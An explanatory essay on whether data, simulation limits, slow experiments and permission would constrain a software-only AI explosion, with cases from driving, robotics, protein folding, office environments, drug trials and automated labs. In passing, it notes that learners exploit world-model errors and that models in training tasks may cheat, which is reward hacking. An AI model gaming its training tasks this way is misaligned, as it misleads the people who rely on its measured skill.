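Simulations can replace some experiments in physics and chemistry, but they take a lot of computing power. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins atom by atom, and the proteins repeatedly folded into the shapes that experiments had found. The largest had only 80 amino acids, whereas a typical human protein has several hundred. Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million chemical calculations, took about six billion processor-hours, or almost 700,000 years on one processor. During a software-only explosion, calculations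 like these would compete with AI research for computing power, unless better software greatly reduced the amount they needed.

In much of biology, more computing power does not help, because nobody knows the rules. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well five models pretrained on measurements of millions of cells could predict changes in a cell's activity when researchers alter one or two of its genes. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding the separate effects of the two changes.

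### Self-driving cars

Most jobs combine known and unknown rules. Engineers understand how a car moves, but they can't work out from physics whether the driver ahead will let somebody merge. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data a simulator needs to make up for the unknown rules. They trained a small network by self-play, with copies of it driving all the simulated cars. The network gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road.

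After about 63 simulated years, the network reached its destination safely in 96.7% of tests in which the other cars followed the recorded paths of human drivers. But it drove aggressively, squeezing through narrow gaps, and caused a collision in 2.1% of the tests. The reward did not favor human driving habits. If every car is a copy of the same driver, strange habits cause no trouble because all the cars share them.

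The researchers then trained a second network on 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the first for departing too far from it. The share of tests in which the first network caused a collision fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for the best existing imitation method, which was trained on 52 days of human driving. Using more than 30 minutes of human data made no clear difference. The rate was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with 30 hours.

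A little real data can therefore supply a convention that a simulator lacks. The experiment is weaker evidence about driving as a whole. The network left the road more often after the change, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%, so its overall success rate stayed almost the same. The recorded cars could not react to the network. The simulator also contained far more real data than the 30 minutes, because its roads and the cars' starting positions came from Waymo's recordings. Each test lasted only nine seconds, so a collision rate of 0.7% means about one collision every 21 minutes of driving.

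Self-play can do much better than this in simulation. Gigaflow, an earlier system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. But Cornelisse and colleagues point out that its developers had to tune nine rewards, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce its approach with other software did not match its performance. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such systems on real roads. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the great advantage of self-play systems is that they encounter many dangerous situations that rarely appear in records of human driving.

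Waymo (2026) uses simulation on a much larger scale. By February 2026 its software had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in virtual worlds. Its newest simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

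Two months later, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* explains that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car down, but could still drive into the water on roads with higher speed limits. Engineers had thought of floods but had not found this fault. Once they knew about it, they could simulate thousands of flooded high-speed roads.

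Other faults also appeared on real roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had driven past closure signs into motorway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. An earlier fault had let cars pass stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software fix in late 2025, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said every car had the fix. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the fix didn't reveal that it was inadequate. The company says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026.

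Despite their faults, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, by the company's own comparison. The recalls mainly show that simulation is better at correcting faults engineers know about than at finding the ones they don't.

Real driving is also necessary to measure how safe a car is. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed people no more often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. A simulator could reduce this requirement if it were shown to be trustworthy. *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waabi, a Waymo competitor, claims a 99.7% realism score from running the same tests in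 simulation and in reality. Such a score covers only situations the company has tested both ways.

### How model-based learners stretch real experience

Waymo's simulator is a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some AI systems build a world model from their own experience and practise inside it. The system acts in the real environment and records its observations, its actions and their results. It trains the world model on these records to predict the next observation and the reward from the current situation and a proposed action. It uses those predictions to improve its behaviour, then returns to the real environment and collects new experience in the situations its new behaviour leads to.

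EfficientZero, the Atari player that Davidson cites, also reanalyzes old games with its latest model to find better moves, so it can learn from the same two hours of play more than once. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on short imagined sequences that begin from real situations in its memory.

The sequences have to be short because errors accumulate. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a 15-step sequence is entirely correct 86% of the time and a 100-step sequence only 37% of the time. Learners also tend to find and exploit errors, since a move that wins only because of a model error looks like a good move until it is tried in the real environment.

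The amount of real experience still needed varies widely. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to teach a robot dog to roll off its back, stand up and walk with about an hour of real practice and no simulator. Robot arms took 8 to 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins. In the video game *Minecraft*, a later version of Dreamer needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, to learn to find diamonds without human examples. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without practicing in the game, but it obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of its attempts.

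### Robots

Physics simulators work well for walking and flying, where engineers can describe most of the relevant forces. Handling objects is harder to simulate because small errors about friction or the softness of a fingertip change the outcome. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved easier scrambles 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time.

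More recent robots learn about objects from video. For V-JEPA 2 (2025), Meta trained a world model on over a million hours of internet video, then on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data then used the model to plan their movements. They picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of trials, but when the task was simply to grasp an object, they grasped a box in only a quarter of trials.

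Nvidia's DreamGen (2025) uses a video model to generate training data for robots. Joel Jang and colleagues recorded people operating a humanoid robot for one kind of task, picking up objects and putting them down. They adapted the model to the robot, used it to generate videos of the robot doing other things, such as pouring and folding, and estimated which movements would produce each video. Training on these videos raised the robot's success rate at new actions from about 11% to 43%, and in new rooms from zero to about 28%. As with π0.5, related data evidently helped, but the robot still failed more than half the time, which makes it too unreliable for factory work.

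Companies have got closer to commercial reliability by letting robots practise their actual jobs. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that training its π*0.6 model on its own attempts and on human corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The robots on the Mercedes production lines succeeded 96% of the time, more often than any of the video-trained robots, but we can't tell from that figure how much of their skill came from simulation.

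### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best example of AI replacing an expensive experiment. In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished structures, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over five decades, so its success doesn't show that AI can learn science without experiments. At the archive's estimate of about $100,000 per structure, replacing the structures would cost about $17 billion.

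John Jumper and colleagues then added self-generated examples. They used a trained version of AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins with known sequences but unknown shapes. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. They reported that this considerably improved accuracy.

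Learning from the earlier network's predictions could help because the proteins were real, so the new network saw many more natural sequences. The researchers also hid parts of the input during training, so the new network had to reach the earlier network's answer from less information. The experimental structures kept the training from drifting away from real protein shapes, and filtering by confidence score removed many of the mistaken predictions. Without experimental structures, there would have been no competent first network to make the predictions.

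AlphaFold may have needed fewer structures than it had. OpenFold, an open reproduction, was almost as accurate early in training with 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, as with the full set, though the full set gave higher accuracy later. Coverage mattered more for the harder problem of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. When Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on this problem, accuracy fell sharply for cases unlike those in the training data.

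The protein archive supports Davidson's position because AI used one collection of expensive measurements to predict hundreds of millions of structures that nobody had measured. It also supports Reed's, since the collection had to exist first. Few other parts of biology have an archive as large, uniform and easy to check.

### Office work

AI companies can imitate most office software much more faithfully than they can imitate a living cell. According to SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website for training models often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. After paying once, a company can reuse the copy for later models. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said that a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000.

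Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also sell them, largely because they can staff a project quickly, and AI companies are building more of their own. Software firms know their own products' quirks best, and some work with AI companies. Others are hostile; Amazon, for example, has sued the AI company Perplexity over its automated shopping tool.

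The tasks set inside these copies account for much of the cost. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or about 550 to 5,500 for each of the roughly 900 occupations in the American O*NET survey. Spending on that scale could therefore achieve a lot, provided that the tasks were good.

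Training on bad tasks wastes computing power as well as money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* multiplies 500,000 tokens per attempt by 64 attempts, at $15 per million tokens, to get $480 each time a company trains on a task. A company that uses each task five times spends $2,400 on computation, more than most tasks cost to make. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and software progress would reduce the cost of computation. But chips would still be scarce during an explosion, and training on a faulty task could teach a model the wrong thing.

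Builders disagree about how expert time limits them. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes environments for training models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses). He warned that going too fast produces "slop". A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both can be true, since accountants are much easier to find than elite security researchers. In either case, somebody who understands the job has to decide what a good result looks like and watch for ways the model could cheat.

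Automated AI researchers could do the programming, test each task thousands of times and look for loopholes. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that AI agents had already built more than 1,800 environments for training its V3.2 model. Reinforcement learning on those invented tasks improved the model's use of unfamiliar software tools in other tests, while training on programming and web search alone did not. The tests also used constructed tasks, so they don't show how the model would do in a real office.

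Simulated office software would still leave out much of an office's work. A copy of a payroll system can reproduce every button and still omit the manager who always submits her figures late, or the unwritten rule about who gets paid first when cash is short. Companies could record these things by interviewing employees or watching them work. An AI system that invented them instead would produce a plausible office, but it would still have to learn the details of any particular office on the job, as a new employee does.

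### Simulated customers and survey respondents

A language model can play the people in an environment. Simulated people match real ones fairly well, at least on questions that resemble earlier ones. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a standard survey as each person would. It matched their answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were.

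Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were just as accurate for experiments that had not been published when OpenAI trained the model. The model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

Simulated survey answers can match real averages and still contain serious errors. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to imitate respondents to an American election survey. Its average answers were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than real people's did. When the researchers calculated how personal characteristics related to opinions, 48% of the relationships differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of the ones that differed ran in the opposite direction. In a larger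 comparison by Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025), which covered 19 studies, models were given detailed information about real people, but the correlation between the models' responses and those people's responses averaged only about 0.2.

Results for shopping show a similar pattern. Benjamin Maier and colleagues (2025) used data from 57 surveys about personal care products, and their models reproduced people's stated intention to buy 90% as reliably as the people themselves did. But the surveys measured intentions rather than purchases, and they covered familiar products such as toothpaste. James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found that training a model on answers from earlier customer surveys improved its predictions about new features of the same kind of product, but not about new kinds of product.

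These simulations could already help an AI manager practise ordinary decisions and rule out some poor ones. They are least reliable about how individuals differ and about products unlike any people have seen, which is roughly where Reed's argument about markets would lead us to expect trouble.

### Whether a model can simulate what it does not understand

According to Transformer, sceptics call the problem a "catch-22" because a model that doesn't understand messy workplaces can't create realistic data about them, and it won't understand them until it has such data. The objection is correct about missing facts. Computation can work out the consequences of what a simulator contains, but it can't reveal an unrecorded fact that nothing in the simulator implies. For example, a model couldn't learn which side of the road the British drive on through self-play in a simulator that contained no information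 about it.

A model can sometimes learn new things from data it generates. AlphaZero discovered chess strategies that no person had taught it, because the rules of the game implied them. Simulation can also prepare a model for facts that nobody knows yet. OpenAI's researchers didn't know the exact friction between their robot's fingers and the cube, so they varied friction, size and many other properties in simulation, and the network learned to adjust to the conditions it met. Automated researchers could similarly train an AI shop manager on thousands of simulated towns whose customers respond differently to prices. The manager would have to work out which kind of town it was in, and could later do the same in a real one. But this training would prepare it only for the differences that the researchers thought to vary.

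Optimists also answer that small amounts of real data can correct a simulator round by round. One example is Swift, an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained it for about 23 simulated days, which took less than an hour of computation. They then flew it on the real track, measured how its actual motion and its camera's position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator and trained it further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. A few real flights were enough because the same kinds of error appeared in every flight.

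Models that learn from text written by other models also need real data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each mainly on the output of the one before, and found that the models got worse and that rare cases disappeared first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided this collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each new generation's output to it. AlphaFold's developers similarly drew a quarter of the training examples from experimental data.

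The amount of real data needed to correct an error depends mostly on how rare the error is. If an error occurs once in every n real trials, a company needs about 3n trials for a 95% chance of seeing it, so an error that occurs once in a million trials takes about 3 million. A thousand new trials would almost certainly expose any particular error that occurs once in a hundred trials, but would have less than a 10% chance of exposing one that occurs once in 10,000.

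Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for work where the important errors are common and an occasional rare mistake is tolerable. That probably includes a lot of accounting, customer service and retail management, where human workers make mistakes too and somebody can usually correct them. Small samples are much less adequate when a rare error can kill someone or ruin a company. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a fault that occurs once in a million trips should appear about every two weeks. With a hundred test cars making 20 trips a day each, it would take about 16 months to appear. The number of rounds of correction also depends on how long feedback takes, so a simulator of drug trials can't be corrected as often as a simulator of drone races.

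## How fast experiments and workplaces can supply data

When simulation can't supply the missing facts, an AI system has to get them from the world, and the world may be slow to provide them. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives a minimum time for learning a task:

learning time ≥ the larger of N/g and k × d

Here N is the number of examples the learner needs, and g is the number it can gather per day. Some learning also has to happen in rounds, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. k is the number of rounds, and d is the feedback delay in days.

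If a task needs a million examples and a company can gather 1,000 a day, collecting them takes 1,000 days. A learner that is 100 times as sample-efficient needs only 10,000 examples, which take 10 days to collect. But three successive two-year drug trials take six years however efficient the learner is.

Companies can sometimes reduce the number of rounds of experiments by running more tests in each one. Suppose a chemist wants the best of 1,000 recipes, and each test of ten recipes narrows her search to a tenth of those remaining. She needs three rounds, while a laboratory that can test all 1,000 at once needs one. Testing everything at once can work for chemicals in small dishes, but nobody would give 1,000 untested drugs to patients at the same time.

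An AI system has to wait for results only when an action is new. UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since, so an AI system could study many years of outcomes within days. It would learn much less from these records about a drug that none of the volunteers had taken.

The model leaves out the time it takes to get permission to begin, which may be the longest wait in many workplaces.

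### Recording a thousand people in every job

In his Forethought essay, Davidson estimates how quickly companies could gather workplace data if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. After four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. (The exact figure is 333.)

If a person needs three years to get good at the job, 300 years is enough for a learner only a hundredth as efficient. Such a learner would still be far more efficient than current language models.

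The recordings would cover common events well. An event that happens to a typical worker once in 30 years would appear about 11 times. An event that happens once in 1,000 working years would have about a 28% chance of appearing. Because the 300 years consist of 1,000 overlapping periods of four months, the recordings might also miss the harvest or the Christmas rush. The recordings would rarely show both a decision and a consequence that took two years to appear. Companies could record different building projects at different stages, but they couldn't see how a choice about one building's foundations affected that building's roof.

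Watching an expert also teaches less than doing the work. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. One mistake puts the imitator in a situation the expert never got into, so it has no example of how to recover. A common remedy is to let the learner act while an expert corrects it, but an employer that allows cameras may not allow this. Davidson expects that AI would have to learn role-specific skills in a similar way, by shadowing the person who does the job like an apprentice, and he accepts that this would be slower.

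Reed's example of TSMC employees wearing cameras was meant to show how much skilled work depends on unwritten knowledge. The Business Times' *Manufacturing’s black art is retiring*, an opinion piece, describes veteran engineers who can tell what is wrong with a machine from its sound or smell. When asked how they know, they answer "I just do". Some manufacturers say it takes two or three engineers to replace one of them.

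Asking these engineers to narrate their work wouldn't help much, since they can't explain what they do. But a neural network doesn't need an explanation if it has recordings of the sound and a record of the fault that engineers later found. The engineers probably learned in much the same way. The article is optimistic about AI and describes a hypothetical system that traces a fall in output to a slight temperature change at an earlier machine. But head cameras don't record smells or vibrations, so factories would need other sensors, and someone would have to work out which ones.

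Jobs with very long horizons are a harder case for Davidson. Transformer, presenting Reed's view, asks how anyone could train AI to run a company successfully for decades when people can't predict how to do it. In the model, d is decades, so even one round takes too long. But human executives don't get many rounds either, so they learn from shorter projects and other companies' histories, which AI could study too. An AI executive might therefore be as good as a human one from the start, though it would take decades to find out whether its long-term decisions were better.

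### What AI companies buy and record

AI companies already pay a lot for work data. Transformer reports that their spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Some guess that generating data uses about 20% of their compute, which would mean billions more spent internally. The data supplier Mercor reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and Surge AI about $1 billion. Davidson, who cites these figures in Forethought, warns that the suppliers' revenue overstates what AI companies spend on expert work, because it includes the suppliers' margins, simpler work and sales to other customers.

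OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour. At that rate, employing Davidson's 1,000 people full-time for four months would cost about $100 million per occupation, or $90 billion for the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET. Paying people an extra $10 an hour to record the jobs they already have would be much cheaper. It would cost about $6 billion for all 900 occupations, which is similar in scale to what the industry spends now.

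The data companies collect still falls well short of this plan. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI had asked contractors to upload real documents from their past and present jobs, along with the instructions that led to them. The contractors had to remove confidential details themselves. The uploads show the request and the finished work, but not the steps in between.

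Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, thinks most businesses have the same gap in their records. He said that much of the context for a decision comes from calls and conversations that nobody records (Neely, 2026, *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)*).

Some companies have begun recording people as they work. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI. In 2025 the start-up Build AI released 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by more than 2,000 factory workers. That is about five years of full-time work, or 1.5% of what Davidson proposes for a single occupation. The footage shows that some workers and factories will accept cameras, but it averages only about five hours per worker, far less than the four months Davidson proposes.

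### Whether companies would share their data

Davidson is more uncertain about whether companies will share their data than about how long it would take to record. A company's private data may give it an advantage over its competitors. If it lets an AI company train a general model on that data, its competitors can use the model too. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

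Davidson's first answer is that an AI company could offer a very high price, perhaps in its own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to its owner. But owners might refuse because they want to keep running their businesses, or they might hold out for more money. In his example of holding out, three companies supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third company gets $4 of that because it has become the scarce supplier.

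No split of the $9 can keep all three companies in the deal, because each would need at least $4 to give up the chance to be the lone holdout, which comes to $12. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would solve the problem in this example, since a company that refused would go back to earning $1. Such a contract would be much harder to arrange with thousands of companies. Davidson says he isn't sure how realistic the example is.

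He finds exclusive deals more convincing. Under such a deal, the AI company trains a separate version of its model on one customer's data, and only that customer can use that version. The customer keeps its advantage, which now lies in an AI system instead of its employees.

How long a company needs to supply enough data under an exclusive deal depends on how efficiently the AI learns. Suppose AI needs 300 years of experience to learn a job. A company with 20 people in that job would take 15 years to supply it alone. If AI needs only three years of experience, the same company could supply it in about two months. Small companies could therefore use exclusive deals only if the explosion had produced AI that learns almost as efficiently as humans. AI companies could reduce the problem by teaching the general parts of a job with data from people they hire, and using the exclusive training only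 for the customer's own practices.

Customers might still not trust the AI company to keep its promise, and employees might resist training their replacements. Davidson doubts that privacy law would be a strong barrier, because companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers, and an AI company could train the model on the customer's own computers. He accepts that heavily regulated industries could see real delays. Wang (2026), in *Why enterprise AI in manufacturing is stuck at the pilot stage*, reports that speakers at an industry forum in Taiwan blamed scattered data, weak governance and security worries more than the abilities of current models. Better AI could organise the scattered data itself, but the company would still have to give it access.

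Davidson's guess of one year for competitive industries depends partly on his argument that once one company in an industry had adopted AI, the others would find it very hard to hold out. A year would leave little time for delays. If negotiations took two months, recording four, training two and a supervised trial four, the process would take the full year, and companies would have to do this for thousands of jobs at the same time. If the first attempt failed, as Reed expects, repeating the recording, training and trial once would add ten months.

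Competition also works faster in some industries than in others. An online shop can lose its customers within months, but patients rarely change hospitals because another one has cheaper administration. Antonoglou, who sells AI models, thinks it may take "a decade or two decades" for companies to rethink how they work. His estimate is about how businesses change, so it isn't a direct answer to Davidson's, but it suggests that companies could be slow to use AI even after it had learned the work.

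An AI company that couldn't get permission could enter an industry itself. Reed suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI might do best by choosing industries to take over one at a time. The company would then own the data from its customers and staff, but it would first have to build or buy the business, which might take longer than negotiating.

### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can speed up

Science has fewer problems with secrecy than business, but its experiments can take much longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this in a 2024 essay about millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that would limit them:

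- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. More intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.
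- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people all take time to deal with.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects powerful AI to get around many of these limits over time. For example, a new laboratory method might replace an experiment on live animals. He guesses that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce.

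His case for a tenfold acceleration is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do, since a small number of people make them, often repeatedly. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

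CRISPR is good evidence that researchers sometimes miss an idea they could have had earlier. But we know about it because the idea worked. Some equally promising ideas failed, and nobody could have known which would work without testing them. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* agrees with Amodei that slow experiments and poor measuring tools are biology's main physical bottlenecks. It points out that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows.

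A reader in a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. That is plausible for the number of experiments, since robots can work all night, but less plausible for the length of each one. If an experiment takes one day of handling and 13 days of waiting for cells to grow, making the handling ten times faster shortens the experiment from 14 days to 13.1.

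### Drug trials

Trials usually take most of the time needed to develop a drug. The trade group BIO (2021) found that American drug programmes that reached approval took 10.5 years on average from the start of human trials. The three phases of trials took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the regulator's review took another 1.3. About 8% of the drugs that entered human trials were approved.

Waiting for the drug to work takes up only part of this time. Insilico Medicine used AI to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease in 18 months. In a later trial, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but about 17 months passed between the first dose in mid-2023 and the announcement of results in November 2024. The other 14 months or so must have gone on recruiting patients, following them up and analysing the results. Better organisation could shorten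 those stages.

Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, so the trial needs many patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/e² patients, where e is the benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If e is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If AI designed a drug with an e of 0.8, 25 per group would be enough to detect the benefit, although regulators would still want more patients to look for side effects.

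Very large trials can sometimes get an answer sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in their COVID vaccine trial, and in under four months they had the 170 infections they needed to show that the vaccine worked. At the same rate of infection, a trial a tenth the size would have taken about ten times as long. Amodei notes that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. He expects that powerful AI could reduce the whole process to about a year for a very effective drug, and that a few attempts would often be enough.

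This approach doesn't work for a benefit that takes decades to appear. Transformer suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Researchers could instead use a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that changes early and predicts the later result. But biomarkers can mislead. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of danger. When American researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Researchers therefore have to wait for the real outcome at least once to find out whether a biomarker is reliable.

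### Materials and computer chips

Some materials take much longer to test than others. A chemist can often measure how well a catalyst works within hours. To find out whether steel will last in a power station, engineers hold it under load at high temperature and wait for it to stretch or break. They often design for 100,000 hours of use, which is more than 11 years. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept one such test going for more than 40 years. Engineers usually extrapolate from shorter tests, but only by a factor of about three, so testing for a 100,000-hour design can still take almost four years.

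Better predictions can shorten some of these tests. Peter Attia and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to charge batteries in ten minutes without wearing them out quickly. Comparing 224 charging methods by testing every battery until it failed would have taken more than 500 days. Instead, they trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, and used a second algorithm to choose which methods to test next. They found good methods in 16 days. But to train the prediction model, they needed data from earlier batteries that researchers had tested until they failed.

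Chip manufacturing is slow and secretive. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that making a wafer, the silicon disc that holds many chips, takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced designs. Factories start new wafers every day and inspect them between steps, so they can find many faults within days. Only faults that first appear in the final tests take months to find, and a factory that had to wait for finished chips before each improvement could complete about four rounds a year.

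*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI analysis can't replace running real wafers. Dirt, drifting machines and small variations in materials can all cause defects, and engineers have to run wafers to see which ones occur. The essay's guess, which nobody has tested, is that even human-level AI with humanoid robots would raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20–30% in the first two or three years. The delay in adding factories is easier to document. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

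### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories can already run far more experiments than people could by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots mixed the ingredients and measured the results, and GPT-5 used them to plan the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and reduced the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve some of the procedures, and the result covers only one protein and one production system.

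The laboratory tested an average of 6,000 mixtures per round. That was plenty, so the laboratory's speed depended mostly on how long each round took and how many rounds it needed.

At MIT, Zhen Zhang, Ju Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called CRESt to look for better fuel-cell catalysts. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and carried out 3,500 tests. It found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, though part of that gain came from replacing some of the expensive palladium with cheaper metals. The system could monitor its experiments through cameras and suggest what had gone wrong, but the researchers still did most of the troubleshooting.

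Laboratories can also get more data from each experiment. Chemists at North Carolina State University (2025) used an automated system that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier systems measured each reaction only after it had finished, which could take up to an hour. The new one changes the mixture continuously and measures it every half second. The researchers reported collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time.

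Automatic measurements are useful only if the laboratory interprets them correctly. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that it had made no new materials. Many of the 41 were probably known compounds that the automatic analysis had misidentified. An AI trained on those results would have learned the same mistakes.

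All these laboratories worked on problems whose results arrive within hours. Their work shows that AI can increase the number of experiments and choose them well, but none of the laboratories shortened a test that takes years.

### Which limit matters most in each field

As AI gets better at learning, the main limit can change from the time needed to gather examples to the time needed for rounds of experiments. Suppose the task that needed a million examples also needed four rounds of 30 days each. The learner that is 100 times as efficient could still gather its examples in 10 days, but the rounds would take 120 days, so making it even more efficient would save no time.

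If an explosion produced the learner that Davidson expects, the table shows what would probably hold it back most in each field.

| Field | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Household and warehouse robots | Volume | Most attempts give a result within minutes, but robots have to make them in many different places |
| Catalysts and other quick laboratory work | Volume | Results take hours, and more robots can test more mixtures |
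| Bookkeeping, customer service and most office work | Permission | Millions of people do the work, but their employers control the records |
| Medical care, law and government | Permission | Privacy rules, licences and public consent restrict both recording and practice |
| Chip production | Delay and permission | Some results take months, and a few companies hold most of the data |
| New drugs | Delay | Patients respond at their own pace, and regulators require successive trials |
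| Materials that must last for decades | Delay | Short tests can miss slow damage |
| Long-term management and policy | Delay | The results take years and nobody can repeat the decision |

A software-only explosion would do most to remove the limit on data volume, because a more efficient learner needs fewer examples. Money and competition can overcome many refusals, so Davidson's one-year guess is most plausible for office work in industries where customers change suppliers easily, and least plausible where a regulator or a single employer can refuse without losing business. For drugs and long-lasting materials, AI could choose better candidates, run more tests at once and find earlier signs of success. But the first reliable evidence about a new 20-year effect would still take close to 20 years, unless an earlier measurement had already been shown to predict similar effects.

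## How data needs change the size and speed of a software-only explosion

A software-only explosion could make AI systems much better at AI research without improving them in many other fields. A shortage of hospital records or factory recordings would limit how many other fields they improve in until companies had collected that data. How far they improve at AI research before progress slows depends on the data that AI research itself uses, and on whether automated researchers could keep improving that data without people.

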